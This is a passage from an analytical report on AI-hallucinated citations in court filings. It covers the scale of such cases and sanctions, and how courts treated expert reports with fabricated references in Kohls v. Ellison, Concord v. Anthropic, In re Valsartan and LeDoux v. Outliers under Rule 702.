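A filing in *Pauliah v. University of Mississippi Medical Center* included invented quotations from depositions, in which witnesses testify under oath before trial. A judge can look up a doubtful case, but to check testimony she needs the transcript, and parties often file only extracts. Invented testimony can also make the two sides appear to disagree about a fact when they do not, and such a disagreement can decide whether a case goes to trial. Rule 11 covers invented testimony too, because whoever signs a filing vouches for its factual claims as well as its legal ones.

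In December 2025, an Illinois judge imposed sanctions of $59,500 in *Jordan v. Chicago Housing Authority*. According to the decision, as quoted in Charlotin's database of AI cases, the lawyers had submitted both false authority and false factual arguments, then misrepresented how far the problem went. As in *Lnu*, the judge treated the conduct after the falsehoods were discovered as the most serious part.

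### How many cases there are

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, began the database *AI Hallucination Cases* in April 2025. It listed 1,455 cases by May 2026. *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports 2,334 by late November. According to Hicks, more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, and most of the rest involve people representing themselves. A few involve experts or judges.

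The database covers decisions from dozens of countries in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on false content from AI. Most entries concern nonexistent cases, false quotations or misdescribed law. Charlotin generally leaves out allegations made only by an opponent, and he excludes fake citations unrelated to AI. The database therefore misses false content that a lawyer quietly withdrew or that nobody noticed. Coverage is best for the United States, where court records are easier to obtain. The database also has small errors that inflate the count, such as listing one Florida appeal, *Russell v. Mells*, twice in the entries for December 2025.

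The count is a poor measure of how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many filings contain AI research that turned out to be correct. Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026) likewise called the 719 cases then on record a tiny fraction of American litigation, but added that undetected fakes make the problem dangerous.

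### Which lawyers file fake citations

In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn used the database to study 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025 in which a court or an opponent attributed errors in a lawyer's filing to AI. Of the 129 firms and public offices involved, half were solo practices and another 40% were firms with 2 to 25 lawyers. Two firms had more than 1,000 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of the cases and the defendant in 31%. Only 34 decisions named the AI tool. About half of those named ChatGPT, and six named a tool from Westlaw, a legal research service.

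Pfefferkorn plausibly suggests that small practices are short of time and support staff. But the study does not compare these shares with the share of all lawsuits that small firms handle, so it cannot show that small-firm lawyers make such errors more often. Large firms may also catch more mistakes before filing. Pfefferkorn left out 160 American cases involving people without lawyers, who outnumbered the lawyers.

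### Do the penalties deter?

Until early 2026, there was little sign that sanctions deterred lawyers from citing fake cases. Pfefferkorn's download of the database in October 2025 contained 117 American entries for lawyers and their staff. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit (2026) counted 239 entries for lawyers in the same database on 18 February, and wrote that the problem "shows no sign of abating". *Fifth Circuit Sanctions Opinion Gives Practical Advice for AI Use* (Coale, 2026) reports that in that case, *Fletcher v. Experian*, the court fined a lawyer $2,500 for fake citations and for evasive answers about them.

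Some lawyers kept citing fake cases after being caught. In *LeTennier*, a New York appeal, a lawyer's papers contained 23 fake citations, many of them filed after he knew about the problem. NYSBA's *Beyond the Mirage* recounts that he told the judges 90% of his citations were accurate, and that they fined him $5,000. Pfefferkorn found five lawyers with more than one fake-citation case, including a family lawyer with four in thirty days.

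Most fines are modest, which may be part of the explanation. In February 2026, Robinson found that most courts had fined lawyers between $500 and $31,000. A busy lawyer who thinks she is unlikely to be caught may not worry much about a fine at the low end of that range. The risk of being caught also varies. The government's lawyers did not flag the fakes in *Lnu*, and in *Lexos*, where the opponent did report them, several months passed before the judge noticed.

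The number of cases then seems to have started falling. Robert reports that Charlotin recorded 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. These figures probably exaggerate the fall, because decisions can take months to reach the database. Subtracting them from the total of 2,334 leaves 944 cases from before 2026, but Social Science Space reported only 719 cases in the whole database in January. If the quarterly figures are based on decision dates, Charlotin has since added about 200 older cases, and is likely to add more from recent quarters too.

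Britain shows no such decline. *76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations* (Lee, 2026) listed 76 confirmed or suspected cases at the start of September, and *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) listed 100 eight weeks later. Some of the 24 additions may be older decisions that Lee had only recently found.

Even so, any fall would be notable, because more people are using AI to prepare court papers. Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer trainees at law firms had used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* reports that more than a third of the civil suits filed in two California counties in 2026, excluding debt collection, show signs of AI use. Those signs don't prove that AI was used, but if use is growing while fabricated-citation cases decline, the risk per AI-assisted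 filing is falling faster than the number of cases.

Charlotin mainly credits better AI models and tools. That explanation is more convincing than deterrence, because most cases involve people who have no licence to lose and often escape with a warning. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) reports that New York state judges have spared non-lawyers large fines. Exceptions include a California appeal court's December 2025 order that a self-represented litigant pay $64,235 in fines and costs. Counting lawyers' cases separately each quarter would test deterrence more fairly, because if penalties matter, those cases should be falling faster than everyone else's.

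The errors may also be getting harder to count. The Fifth Circuit observed that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). An opponent who searches for every cited case would find them all and might not check further.

### Why science is harder to check

Courts can enforce these rules partly because a nonexistent case is easy to expose. Free Law Project, the non-profit Hicks writes for, offers software that compares citations with more than 18 million in its collection and flags those it cannot find. Robinson found that *Hockett* was fake by looking up its docket number in her own court's records and searching for the case on Westlaw. No collection is complete, but courts number their cases and keep the files, so a judge can check the original record when a case is missing from a database.

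No office keeps a comparable record of scientific papers, which come from thousands of journals and preprint repositories. A failed search therefore does not prove that a paper was invented, so Zhao and colleagues could only estimate the number of fakes.

Confirming that a source exists also proves less in science than in law. A judicial opinion has authority because a court issued it, so a judge can rely on it once she knows that it exists, that the lawyer has described it accurately and that it has not been overturned. A scientific paper can meet the equivalent conditions and still be false, like the study of 4,000 imaginary mechanics in the solvent case.

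## What have courts done when an expert's report cites studies that do not exist?

Judges have dealt with far fewer invented studies than invented court cases, and their rulings on the studies conflict. A federal judge in Minnesota excluded an expert over three bad references, while a court-appointed official in New Jersey accepted an expert with ten. A California judge struck one paragraph of a declaration. In Washington State, excluding an expert ended the lawsuit. In all four cases, the opposing side found the errors.

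### Kohls v. Ellison

Minnesota law prohibits spreading deepfakes (realistic fake recordings or images) in some circumstances to injure a political candidate or influence an election. Christopher Kohls and Mary Franson argued that the law violates freedom of speech and asked for a preliminary injunction, which would stop the state from enforcing it while the case continued. Attorney General Keith Ellison responded with declarations (written statements made under penalty of perjury) from two experts on misinformation, Jevin West of the University of Washington and Jeff Hancock, who directs the Social Media Lab at Stanford.

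Hancock had drafted part of his declaration by asking OpenAI's GPT-4o to turn his bullet points into paragraphs. According to the law firm Dechert (2024), he had typed "[cite]" after the points that needed a source, as a reminder to add one later. GPT-4o replaced the reminders with made-up references, and Hancock did not notice when he read the draft. Two of the cited articles did not exist, and a third citation listed the wrong authors.

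The plaintiffs' lawyers spotted the fabrication and raised it when they asked the court to exclude both declarations. Ellison's office then contacted Hancock, who admitted the errors. The office told the court it had not known about them and asked to file a corrected declaration, although the deadline had passed.

On 10 January 2025, Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota excluded Hancock's whole declaration because he had sworn to a document with fake citations (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Plaintiffs’ Motion to Exclude*). She wrote that this "shatters his credibility with this Court", even if the mistake was innocent and his points were accurate. She accepted almost everything the state said in his defence, agreeing that he was qualified and finding his explanation plausible. She did not think he had cited fake sources on purpose,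 and she praised him and Ellison for admitting the errors promptly. She did not object to his using AI for research.

Hancock had told the court that he usually checks the references in his academic articles with software, but had not done so here. Provinzino found this particularly troubling, because she would expect more care with a sworn document. Her criticism is close to the *Kumho Tire* benchmark, that experts should be as rigorous in court as they are in their professional work, although she did not put it in those terms.

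She did not, however, do a full *Daubert* analysis. Judges decide preliminary injunctions quickly and on incomplete evidence, and courts in the Eighth Circuit, which includes Minnesota, have treated Rule 702 as relaxed or inapplicable at that stage. Provinzino instead assessed each expert's "competence, personal knowledge and credibility" and used the *Daubert* cases as a guide. There was also no jury to protect, so excluding Hancock meant only that she would not consider what he had written.

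The plaintiffs argued that West's declaration contradicted a book he had published in 2020. Provinzino kept the declaration, reasoning that the factual basis of an expert's opinion ordinarily affects its credibility rather than its admissibility. A nonexistent source is arguably a defect in the factual basis too. But because she was judging both men on credibility, she could exclude Hancock without deciding whether his errors would have kept him out of a trial. *Kohls* is therefore weaker authority on Rule 702 than lawyers who cite it tend to suggest.

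Provinzino decided not to consider Hancock's testimony at all, so she denied as moot the state's request to submit a corrected declaration. The exclusion probably did little harm to the state's case, since West addressed many of the same points. Provinzino denied the injunction in a separate order, on grounds that did not depend on Hancock's testimony, and the Eighth Circuit affirmed that decision.

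### Concord Music v. Anthropic

The bad reference in *Concord* pointed to a real article. Music publishers were suing Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, over its use of song lyrics, and they wanted records of users' prompts and Claude's answers. The court had ordered Anthropic to hand over a statistically significant sample, and the two sides disagreed about its size. Olivia Chen, a data scientist at Anthropic, supported a smaller sample in a declaration that cited an article from the journal *The American Statistician*.

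The publishers' lawyer, Matthew Oppenheim, told the judge at the start of a hearing on 13 May 2025 that the article was fictitious, according to Law360's *Did AI Co. Anthropic's Expert Cite AI-Hallucinated Study?* (2025). The citation, reproduced in *Anthropic’s attorney from Latham* (2025) on the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World, attributed "A Statistician's Guide to Making Sound Inferences from Noisy Data" to Julien Dutant and Julia Staffel.

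Two days later, in the sworn *Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365*, one of Anthropic's lawyers stated that a colleague had found a suitable article through Google and that she had given Claude the link and asked for a properly formatted citation (Dukanovic, 2025). Claude returned the right journal, year and link but the wrong title and authors. The article was by Owen McGrath and Kevin Burke and concerned margins of error for rare events. The lawyers who checked the citation opened the link, read the article and corrected the volume and page numbers, but did not notice the wrong title and authors. They also missed smaller errors that Claude introduced into two other citations, such as changing "Windward Environmental" to "Lower Windward Environmental".

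The publishers wanted the judge to strike Chen's whole declaration, as Provinzino had done with Hancock's. In Concord Music Group's *Publishers’ Response to Declaration of Ivana Dukanovic Related to ECF No. 365* (2025), they also argued that Chen herself had not explained how she prepared her declaration, and that her lawyer's account of it was hearsay. They added that the real article recommended a margin of error anywhere between 10% and 50%, which hardly supported Anthropic's argument that Chen's 25% figure was "widely accepted". That objection would have applied even if the citation had been accurate.

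In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Joint Discovery Submissions* (2025), Magistrate Judge Susan van Keulen struck only the paragraph of Chen's declaration that relied on the article. She called the citation "a plain and simple AI hallucination" but distinguished *Kohls*, because a person had found the article and the link led to it. She also criticized the lawyers' checking, writing that it was unclear how anyone checking by hand could have missed a completely different title. She added that the error undermined the credibility of the rest of the declaration and that this was a factor in her decision on the sample.

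The size of the sample gives a rough idea of what the error may have cost Anthropic. The usual formula for the number of records needed is:

n = z² × (1 − p) / (p × e²)

Here z is 1.96, for 95% confidence. The expected share of relevant records, p, was 0.00006, or 6 in 100,000. The margin of error, e, is a fraction of that share, so a margin of 25% means the estimate could be off by 1.5 records per 100,000 in either direction.

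| Proposed by | Margin of error | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 25% | about 1 million |
| The judge | 11.3% | about 5 million |
| The publishers | 5% | about 25.6 million |

These results fit the figures of 1 million, 5 million and 25 million in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge van Keulen strikes part of Anthropic's Olivia Chen's declaration* (2025). At the hearing, both sides' experts had accepted that any margin from 10% to 25% would be statistically valid, so Anthropic's proposal was just inside the acceptable range, but the judge ordered five times as many records. Chen's lost credibility may have contributed. However, van Keulen also said she was balancing the burden on Anthropic against the needs of the case, and she might have chosen a similar figure anyway.

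### In re Valsartan

*Kohls* and *Concord* both concerned preliminary or procedural questions. *In re Valsartan, Losartan, and Irbesartan Products Liability Litigation* brought together many lawsuits over blood-pressure drugs contaminated with NDMA, a chemical linked to cancer. In that litigation, the expert's opinion was meant to help a jury decide the central question of whether the contamination had caused the plaintiff's illness.

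The plaintiff's expert, a toxicologist named Sawyer, had used an AI tool to search for literature, and ten references in his report were wrong. The defendants' lawyers questioned him about them at his deposition on 2 May 2025. The two sides' briefs later gave very different accounts of what he said, and The Volokh Conspiracy's *Expert Report Admitted Despite AI Hallucinations in Citations* quotes from them.

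The plaintiff said Sawyer had "forthrightly explained" that he used AI, but according to the defendants, he first testified that the articles existed and that he had read them, including "Yuan 2027", which was dated two years in the future. They said he also recalled reviewing another paper and including a working link to it. He admitted only after repeated questions, they said, that the citations were false and had come from either Google or AI. They thought his conduct was worse than Hancock's because he never identified the tool.

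The parties also disagreed about how much the references mattered. The plaintiff's lawyers said most of them appeared only in two pages of general background on NDMA, such as how the body processes it and how people are exposed to it. One was a broken link to a real Food and Drug Administration announcement, and another involved the right studies with scrambled details. Another concerned the Bradford Hill criteria, which scientists use to judge whether an association is causal. The lawyers said Sawyer had not used that reference in his own causal analysis.

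The defendants replied that Sawyer had based his opinion on causation partly on the false sources. They pointed to his testimony that he had taken wording directly from the sources when drafting parts of the report. If that is right, the problem went beyond the reference list. Because the articles did not exist, a tool had presumably written sentences that Sawyer presented as published toxicology.

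On 3 September 2025, Thomas Vanaskie, a retired appeals judge appointed by the court as special master for parts of the litigation, declined to exclude Sawyer. He concluded that Sawyer's opinions were "otherwise the product of reliable scientific methodology". The defence could cross-examine Sawyer at trial about his failure to check his sources, and the plaintiff might have to pay some of the defence's costs. Vanaskie thus treated the false citations as mostly a matter for the jury. Whether the amended Rule 702 allowed this is open to dispute.

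No jury heard the cross-examination he had in mind, because District Judge Renée Marie Bumb granted the defendants summary judgment, a decision without a trial. She held that this made their appeal to her over Sawyer moot, but they may object again if another plaintiff in the litigation relies on him. The ruling stands, but no higher judge has decided whether it was correct.

### LeDoux v. Outliers

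Joann LeDoux, a nurse and officer in the U.S. Army, sued the makers of supplements that were supposed to improve thinking. According to Kim (2026), a lawyer at Dechert, she alleged that the supplements contained amphetamines, which made her fail a military drug test and led to a court-martial that destroyed her career. The federal court in Tacoma, Washington, issued several steadily harsher orders about her expert evidence during 2026.

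On 9 January, the court excluded a group of her experts on procedural grounds. It noted in a footnote that at least one of their reports contained hallucinated citations, according to *Federal Court Excludes Expert for AI 'Hallucinated' Citations* on NWSidebar, the state bar association's blog. By early February, the court had also dismissed all claims that the supplements were adulterated with amphetamines.

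The fullest account of the errors is in the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order to Show Cause* (2026), which Judge Tiffany Cartwright issued on 4 February. The defendants had compiled tables of suspect citations and quotations from LeDoux's filings. Cartwright looked up more than a dozen quotations attributed to expert evidence and found none of them in the cited documents. One was a statement about stimulants degrading after production, attributed to James Kababick, an expert on LeDoux's side, which did not appear in his deposition. LeDoux's lawyer filed a correction with a genuine quotation from Kababick, but that quotation made a different point.

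Kababick's own report cited several articles that did not exist or that it attributed to the wrong authors, and the defendants listed ten faulty citations. One was to a paper on distinguishing similar drug molecules, supposedly by Bynum and others in *Forensic Chemistry* in 2022. Kranenburg and others had published a paper with nearly the same title in *Forensic Science International* in 2019, and Bynum was not among its authors. Someone who searched for the title would probably find the real paper and might not check the authors, journal or year.

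A report by another of LeDoux's experts, Ronald Shippee, cited the same articles with the same mistakes. Two experts might each get bad references from a chatbot, but they would be unlikely to get an identical set. Cartwright suspected that LeDoux's lawyer had been so involved in drafting the reports that she had jeopardized the experts' independence. Cartwright ordered the lawyer to explain under oath where every false citation came from and to name any AI programs she had used.

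At a hearing a week later, the lawyer "vehemently" denied using AI in her filings, according to Law360's *LeDoux v. Outliers Inc et al* (2026). She eventually admitted that two AI tools had generated the false citations, that she had not checked them, and that she had helped prepare the expert reports. The experts apparently had not checked the citations either. NWSidebar's *Federal Court* (2026) reports that on 24 July the court fined her $3,000 and required her to certify in every later filing in the case that she had verified all citations. The court noted that she had done little about the errors when opposing lawyers first raised them, and that a "corrected" filing still contained some of the same false citations. It left the consequences for the expert reports to a later ruling.

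That ruling came on 18 August. LeDoux had opposed the defendants' motion for summary judgment with an expert report that also contained several hallucinated citations. The court found that these citations made the expert's opinions inherently unreliable under Rule 702, and it excluded the opinions. Without the expert, LeDoux did not have enough evidence to go to trial. The court dismissed her claims with prejudice, so she cannot bring them again. Law360's *Bot Errors Doom Expert's Credibility In Tainted-Supplement Suit* describes the witness as a key expert.

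Like Provinzino, the court found that the citations "shatter" the expert's credibility. But Provinzino wrote this after declining to apply Rule 702 in full, whereas the Tacoma court was explaining why testimony failed that rule. This makes *LeDoux* the stronger precedent for a lawyer who wants to exclude an expert before trial, although it is an unpublished trial court decision and does not bind other judges.

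Fake citations were only one reason LeDoux's case failed. Before the August ruling, she had already lost some of her experts on procedural grounds and all of her adulteration claims, which were central to her complaint. But the case shows that an expert's false references can harm a client much more than a lawyer's usually do. The lawyer who had used the AI tools paid $3,000, while the August ruling ended LeDoux's remaining claims for good.

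### Disputes that produced no ruling on reliability

Parties sometimes withdraw a bad report before a judge can decide whether it is admissible. In *Khoury v. Intermountain Healthcare*, a whistleblower in Utah sued a hospital group on the government's behalf over claims for public money. The whistleblower's expert report covered the conditions for payment under the public health insurance programs Medicare and Medicaid. Mealey's reported in *Expert Withdrawn After AI Use Causes ‘Litany’ of Errors* (2025) that the expert's use of AI had produced fabricated quotations, citations and references to regulations.

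The plaintiff's side quickly asked to replace the expert. The defendants asked the court to exclude him and award costs, complaining that the report had thrown the exchange of expert evidence "into disarray", according to *How Unchecked AI Exposes Expert Opinions to Exclusion* (2025), by the law firm Willkie. Willkie writes that the case ended before the court decided any of these requests, but Mealey's reports that the judge denied the request to exclude the expert as moot on 7 August 2025 because the plaintiff had withdrawn the report. On either account, the court did not rule on whether the testimony was reliable.

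The federal government then stepped in and had the case dismissed on 30 September. Giampetruzzi, Montes and Mavromatis (2025), in *Dismissal of False Claims Act Lawsuit Tainted by Expert’s AI Hallucinations*, note that the whistleblower cannot sue again, although the government could. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the report contributed to the dismissal.

An expert's use of AI can cause trouble at trial for reasons other than false references. In a Texas lawsuit over a factory explosion, the victims' lawyers claimed that ChatGPT had written more than 80% of a report by an expert for the manufacturer 3M. According to CBS News' *Use of AI backfires on an expert witness at trial* (2026), one of his prompts asked the chatbot to show that 3M was "0% at fault". A prompt like this may damage an expert more than an invented reference would, because it suggests that he chose his conclusion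 before doing the analysis. He faced questions about the prompt in front of the jury, much as Vanaskie had envisaged for Sawyer.

Invented studies can also reach a judge through a legal filing, without an expert. In September 2026, a federal judge in Washington, D.C., Christopher Cooper, criticized the U.S. Department of Health and Human Services over a filing that contained AI-generated falsehoods, including studies that do not exist, according to Raw Story's *Judge humiliates RFK Jr. over filing loaded with AI-generated studies* (2026). When a party cites research directly in a brief, the other side has no expert to depose about it. The defendants in *Valsartan* got Sawyer to admit that his references were false by questioning him in a deposition.

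### Why the results differ

The four decided cases differ in several ways that might explain their outcomes.

| Case | Stage | Bad citations | Importance to the opinion | Candour | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Kohls* (January 2025) | Preliminary injunction | 3 | Judge excluded him even if his points were accurate | Expert admitted the errors promptly | Whole declaration excluded, correction refused |
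| *Concord* (May 2025) | Dispute over evidence-gathering | 3, one of them serious | Real article existed behind the serious error | Lawyer explained within two days | One paragraph struck, credibility reduced |
| *Valsartan* (September 2025) | Before trial | 10 | Disputed; plaintiff said mostly background | Disputed; defendants said he first vouched for the articles | Expert allowed, subject to cross-examination |
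| *LeDoux* (August 2026) | Summary judgment | Several | Court found the opinions unreliable | Lawyer denied using AI, then conceded it | Expert excluded, case dismissed |

The number of bad citations explains very little. Hancock had three and lost his whole declaration, while Sawyer had ten and kept his opinion.

Candour matters a great deal when judges sanction lawyers, but it explains less about their rulings on experts. Hancock was the most candid of the experts, and Provinzino excluded him anyway. Vanaskie let Sawyer testify, though Sawyer was much less candid if the defendants described his deposition accurately. This may be because a fine is meant to punish and deter misconduct, whereas a ruling on an expert is supposed to decide whether the court can use the testimony. An apology can reduce the blame for a mistake without making the testimony more reliable.

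The stage of the case seems to affect the consequences of exclusion more than its likelihood. The two courts that excluded an expert did so at very different stages. Minnesota still had another expert and won the motion, while LeDoux had nobody to replace hers and lost the case. Rule 702 requires the proponent to show that testimony is reliable, however badly she needs it, so LeDoux's lack of a replacement gave the judge no reason to be more reluctant to exclude her expert.

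A better explanation, at least for the two lenient rulings, is that something sound remained once the bad citation was removed. Van Keulen had a real article in front of her, and Vanaskie concluded that Sawyer's method was reliable without the false references. The explanation also fits *LeDoux*, where the court found that the citations made the opinions themselves unreliable. It does not fit *Kohls*, where Provinzino refused to let Hancock try to support his declaration with genuine research. He could probably have done so for much of it, since he stood by every point he had made and his expertise was not in doubt.

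The remaining difference is what each decision-maker thought a false citation showed. Provinzino treated it as evidence about the witness, and concluded that she could not trust someone who had sworn to sources he had not checked. Vanaskie treated it as evidence about particular passages in a report, and asked whether the method held up without them. The Tacoma court combined the two approaches, treating the expert's lost credibility as a reason to find his opinions unreliable. This explanation is tentative because there are only four rulings, each by a different judge or special master. But it would account for why Hancock's testimony was excluded despite his honesty, while Sawyer's was not excluded despite his ten errors.

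## Does a fake citation make testimony inadmissible, or only less believable?

A fake citation can make testimony inadmissible or only less believable. Under Rule 702, admissibility should depend on whether the expert's opinion has enough real support without the false source, and the party offering the testimony has to show that it does. Judges have not settled on this approach, though. Some exclude everything the expert wrote because they no longer trust the expert, and others admit the testimony and leave the false citation to cross-examination.

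### Exclude the report, strike the citation, or leave it to the jury

In the District of Minnesota's *Kohls v. Ellison*, Judge Provinzino refused to consider any of Jeff Hancock's declaration. The best argument for excluding everything is that a judge cannot look up every statement in a long report and has to take much of it on trust. An expert who cites an invented source has vouched for at least one source without opening it, and may have done the same elsewhere. Provinzino also had reasons unrelated to the quality of Hancock's science: signing under penalty of perjury is supposed to make a witness careful, fake sources waste the opponent's money and the court's time, and she thought experts should face the same consequences as lawyers.

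Those last reasons justify a penalty better than they justify a finding that testimony is unreliable. If an expert found 97 references herself and took three fake ones from a chatbot, the fakes are weak evidence about the other 97.

A judge can instead strike the false citation, along with any statement that depends on it, and ask whether the rest meets Rule 702. Judge van Keulen did something like this in *Concord*, although she was settling a dispute about sample size, not deciding what a jury could hear. This approach follows the text of the rule most closely, because conditions (b) to (d) concern the testimony's basis, methods and application, not the witness's character. It also keeps the loss in proportion to the error. But a party risks little by including false sources if the judge can do no more than remove them. The judge also has to work out which conclusions depended on which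 sources, sometimes relying only on the expert's word.

In *Valsartan*, the special master, Thomas Vanaskie, left the matter to cross-examination and a possible order for costs. The argument for this approach is that although few jurors could assess a dispute about statistical methods, anyone can understand that an expert claimed to have read an article that doesn't exist. An order for costs would then repay the opponent for the work of discovering the fake citation. But jurors who stop trusting the expert still don't know what the real literature shows. And since the proponent must satisfy the judge on every condition of Rule 702 before the jury hears the testimony, cross-examination is a proper remedy only for testimony that has already met those conditions.

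The Drug and Device Law Blog argues that *Kohls* reached the right result for the wrong reason, because invented references are a symptom of a deeper problem. An expert may not simply repeat another expert's opinion, and the blog says the same rule should apply to a chatbot's. It cites *In re Celsius Network* (2023), in which a bankruptcy judge excluded a 172-page report that AI had produced within 72 hours. The expert had not reviewed the sources cited in the report. In *Ferlito v. Harbor Freight Tools* (2025), by contrast, a judge admitted the testimony of an expert who had finished his report before he asked ChatGPT how best to secure a hammer head.

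How a false reference got into a report matters. Hancock supplied the points in his declaration and GPT-4o supplied the wording and the fake sources, so the opinion was still largely his. If software also does the reasoning, striking the reference still leaves reasoning that did not come from an expert.

### Is the expert's credibility the judge's business?

A common objection to using *Kohls* as a model for trials is that a gatekeeping judge should rule only on reliability and leave credibility to the jury. Provinzino did not have to address it because a judge decides a preliminary injunction without a jury. The objection is strong when a jury will decide the case. Suppose that the toxicologist in the solvent case has sound data and a sound method but once exaggerated her qualifications in an unrelated lawsuit. Jurors can hear about that and decide whether to believe her, so a judge who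 excluded her testimony because of it would be taking over the jury's role.

But some questions of honesty belong to the judge. Rule 104(a) requires the judge to decide the facts on which admissibility depends, which may require deciding whether to believe the expert. If the toxicologist testifies that she read 40 studies and derived her estimate of a doubled risk from them, the judge must decide whether that is more likely than not true. An invented study among the 40 is evidence against her account. The judge can consider the fake when deciding how the toxicologist formed her opinion, and leave the jury to decide whether the opinion is right.

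In *LeDoux*, the Tacoma court inferred that the expert's opinions were unreliable because the expert had lost credibility. That inference is defensible because if a judge can no longer believe an expert's account of what he read and did, the proponent may have no other way to prove that the opinion had a sufficient basis.

### The ten *Valsartan* references under Rule 702

The two sides in *Valsartan* disagreed about what the toxicologist, Sawyer, had done with his ten bad references, so the case is a good example of how the rule should work.

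Some of the ten citations can be set aside at once. Correcting the broken link and the scrambled details of real studies would not change the evidence. Many genuine sources describe the Bradford Hill criteria for causation, so losing that reference would not cast doubt on the method. The plaintiff called most of the others background on NDMA, the contaminant in the drugs.

Condition (b) requires sufficient facts or data. A study that does not exist contributes no data, so the judge should disregard it and look at what is left. If the causation opinion rested on other, genuine studies, as the plaintiff argued, disregarding the nonexistent ones does not weaken it. If it rested on the nonexistent sources, as the defendants argued, the plaintiff would need to point to real studies already in Sawyer's analysis that could support it. Otherwise only Sawyer's word would connect the data to his conclusion,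 and under *Joiner* a judge need not accept that.

A citation labeled "background" may still be part of an expert's causation analysis. According to the plaintiff's own brief, quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, the background citations covered oxidative stress and DNA repair, ways NDMA might damage cells. Biological plausibility, one of the Bradford Hill criteria, means that the proposed cause fits what scientists know about how the disease develops, as the Second Circuit explained in *Rutledge v. Walgreen Co* (2026), a case about the painkiller acetaminophen. If Sawyer relied on the background pages when he judged plausibility, they were part of his causation analysis wherever they appeared in the report. To find out, the judge would have to compare those pages with Sawyer's discussion of plausibility.

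Condition (c) requires reliable principles and methods. Both sides could agree that a Bradford Hill analysis is an accepted method, but an expert who uses it normally gathers the relevant published studies and examines each one against the criteria. He can use AI to find articles and still follow that method if he then reads them, but not if he accepts whatever the tool returns, because he cannot examine the results of a study he has never seen. The plaintiff maintains that this lapse affected only an introductory section, while the defendants maintain that it affected the analysis.

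Condition (d) requires the expert to apply the method reliably to the facts. The most damaging evidence on this condition was Sawyer's testimony that he had copied wording directly from the false sources. The defendants said he had also agreed that some of the language was quoted from "Yuan", the article dated 2027. This does not prove their case, because he might have copied the wording only into the background pages. But if it appeared in his reasoning about causation, part of that reasoning came from software that had fabricated its source.

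| Condition | If the false sources were only background | If they supported the causation opinion |
|---|---|---|
| (b) Sufficient facts or data | Probably met, because the important studies are real | Not met unless other real studies in the analysis are enough |
| (c) Reliable methods | Probably met, despite careless searching | Doubtful, because he did not read studies he claimed to assess |
| (d) Reliable application | Probably met | Probably not met, because invented text replaced part of the analysis |

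The result depends mainly on a question of fact, which is how Sawyer reached his opinion on causation. The number of bad references matters much less, since even one could be enough to exclude the opinion if he relied on it. The plaintiff has the burden of proof and would lose if the judge found the two accounts equally likely. If Sawyer first swore that he had read the nonexistent articles, as the defendants said, the judge had a reason to doubt his assurance that they were unimportant.

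### The "liberal thrust" of the rules

Vanaskie found that Sawyer's opinions rested on a reliable method and "good grounds". He invoked "the liberal thrust of the Federal Rules of Evidence", the flexibility of the *Daubert* inquiry, and the jury's role in judging credibility. In the part of his ruling that The Volokh Conspiracy reprinted, he did not go through the conditions one by one or say which side's account he accepted.

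David Bernstein, a law professor at George Mason University, has criticized this kind of reasoning for years. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Amended Federal Rule of Evidence 702 on Expert Evidence*, he complained that many judges ignored the text of the rule and relied on older decisions that contradicted it. In Reason's *The Second Circuit's Problematic Rule 702 Analysis in its Recent Tylenol Decision* (2026), he argued that *Daubert* is no longer the operative standard and that any earlier case law that conflicts with the amendments is void. He isn't a neutral observer, since an article he co-wrote in 2015 inspired the 2023 amendment, according to his biography in *The Amended Rule of Evidence 702 on Testimony by Expert Witnesses*.

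Bernstein's *Reason* post criticised the Second Circuit, but his criticism also fits Vanaskie's ruling closely. The Supreme Court mentioned the rules' "liberal thrust" in *Daubert* to explain why they had displaced the rigid *Frye* test, not to tell judges to resolve doubts in favour of admitting an expert. Under the amended rule, doubts weigh against admission because the proponent bears the burden of proof.

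The best reply is that an outdated phrase does no harm if the judge also makes the finding the rule requires. Bernstein accepts that a court can cite *Daubert* and still conduct the right inquiry. Vanaskie did say that the method was reliable, and the amended rule did not require him to decide whether the opinion was correct. If he was satisfied that the false sources played no part in the causation opinion, he could have admitted Sawyer's testimony under the amended rule without mentioning any "liberal thrust."

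This reply supports the result better than it supports the reasoning. The parties disagreed about whether Sawyer had used the false sources to reach his conclusion, and a general preference for admitting testimony cannot settle that question. Leaving it to cross-examination would be the mistake that the committee wrote the amendment to stop.

### How strictly appeal courts enforce the amendment

Appeal courts still differ, and the most prominent recent decision reversed a trial judge for being too strict. The families in *Rutledge* claimed that taking acetaminophen, the active ingredient in Tylenol, during pregnancy had caused autism and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in their children. Judge Denise Cote excluded all five of their original experts on causation and ended about 550 cases. On 13 July 2026, the Second Circuit held that she had wrongly excluded three of the five.

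The families' main expert was Andrea Baccarelli, dean of Harvard's school of public health. He had assessed autism and ADHD in a single Bradford Hill analysis, which Cote thought obscured weaknesses in the evidence on each. The appeal judges replied that researchers outside the litigation had also considered the two together. They also objected to Cote's treatment of a study that measured the drug in newborns' first stool and found 2.43 times the usual risk of ADHD, with a confidence interval from 1.41 to 4.21. Cote had held that the wide interval made the study less reliable. The appeal judges thought the jury should weigh this.

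The court said its approach was consistent with the 2023 amendment. Trial judges must take a "hard look" at whether an expert applied his method reliably, but must not decide the matter based on how persuasive they find him. The judges admitted this was "easier said than done".

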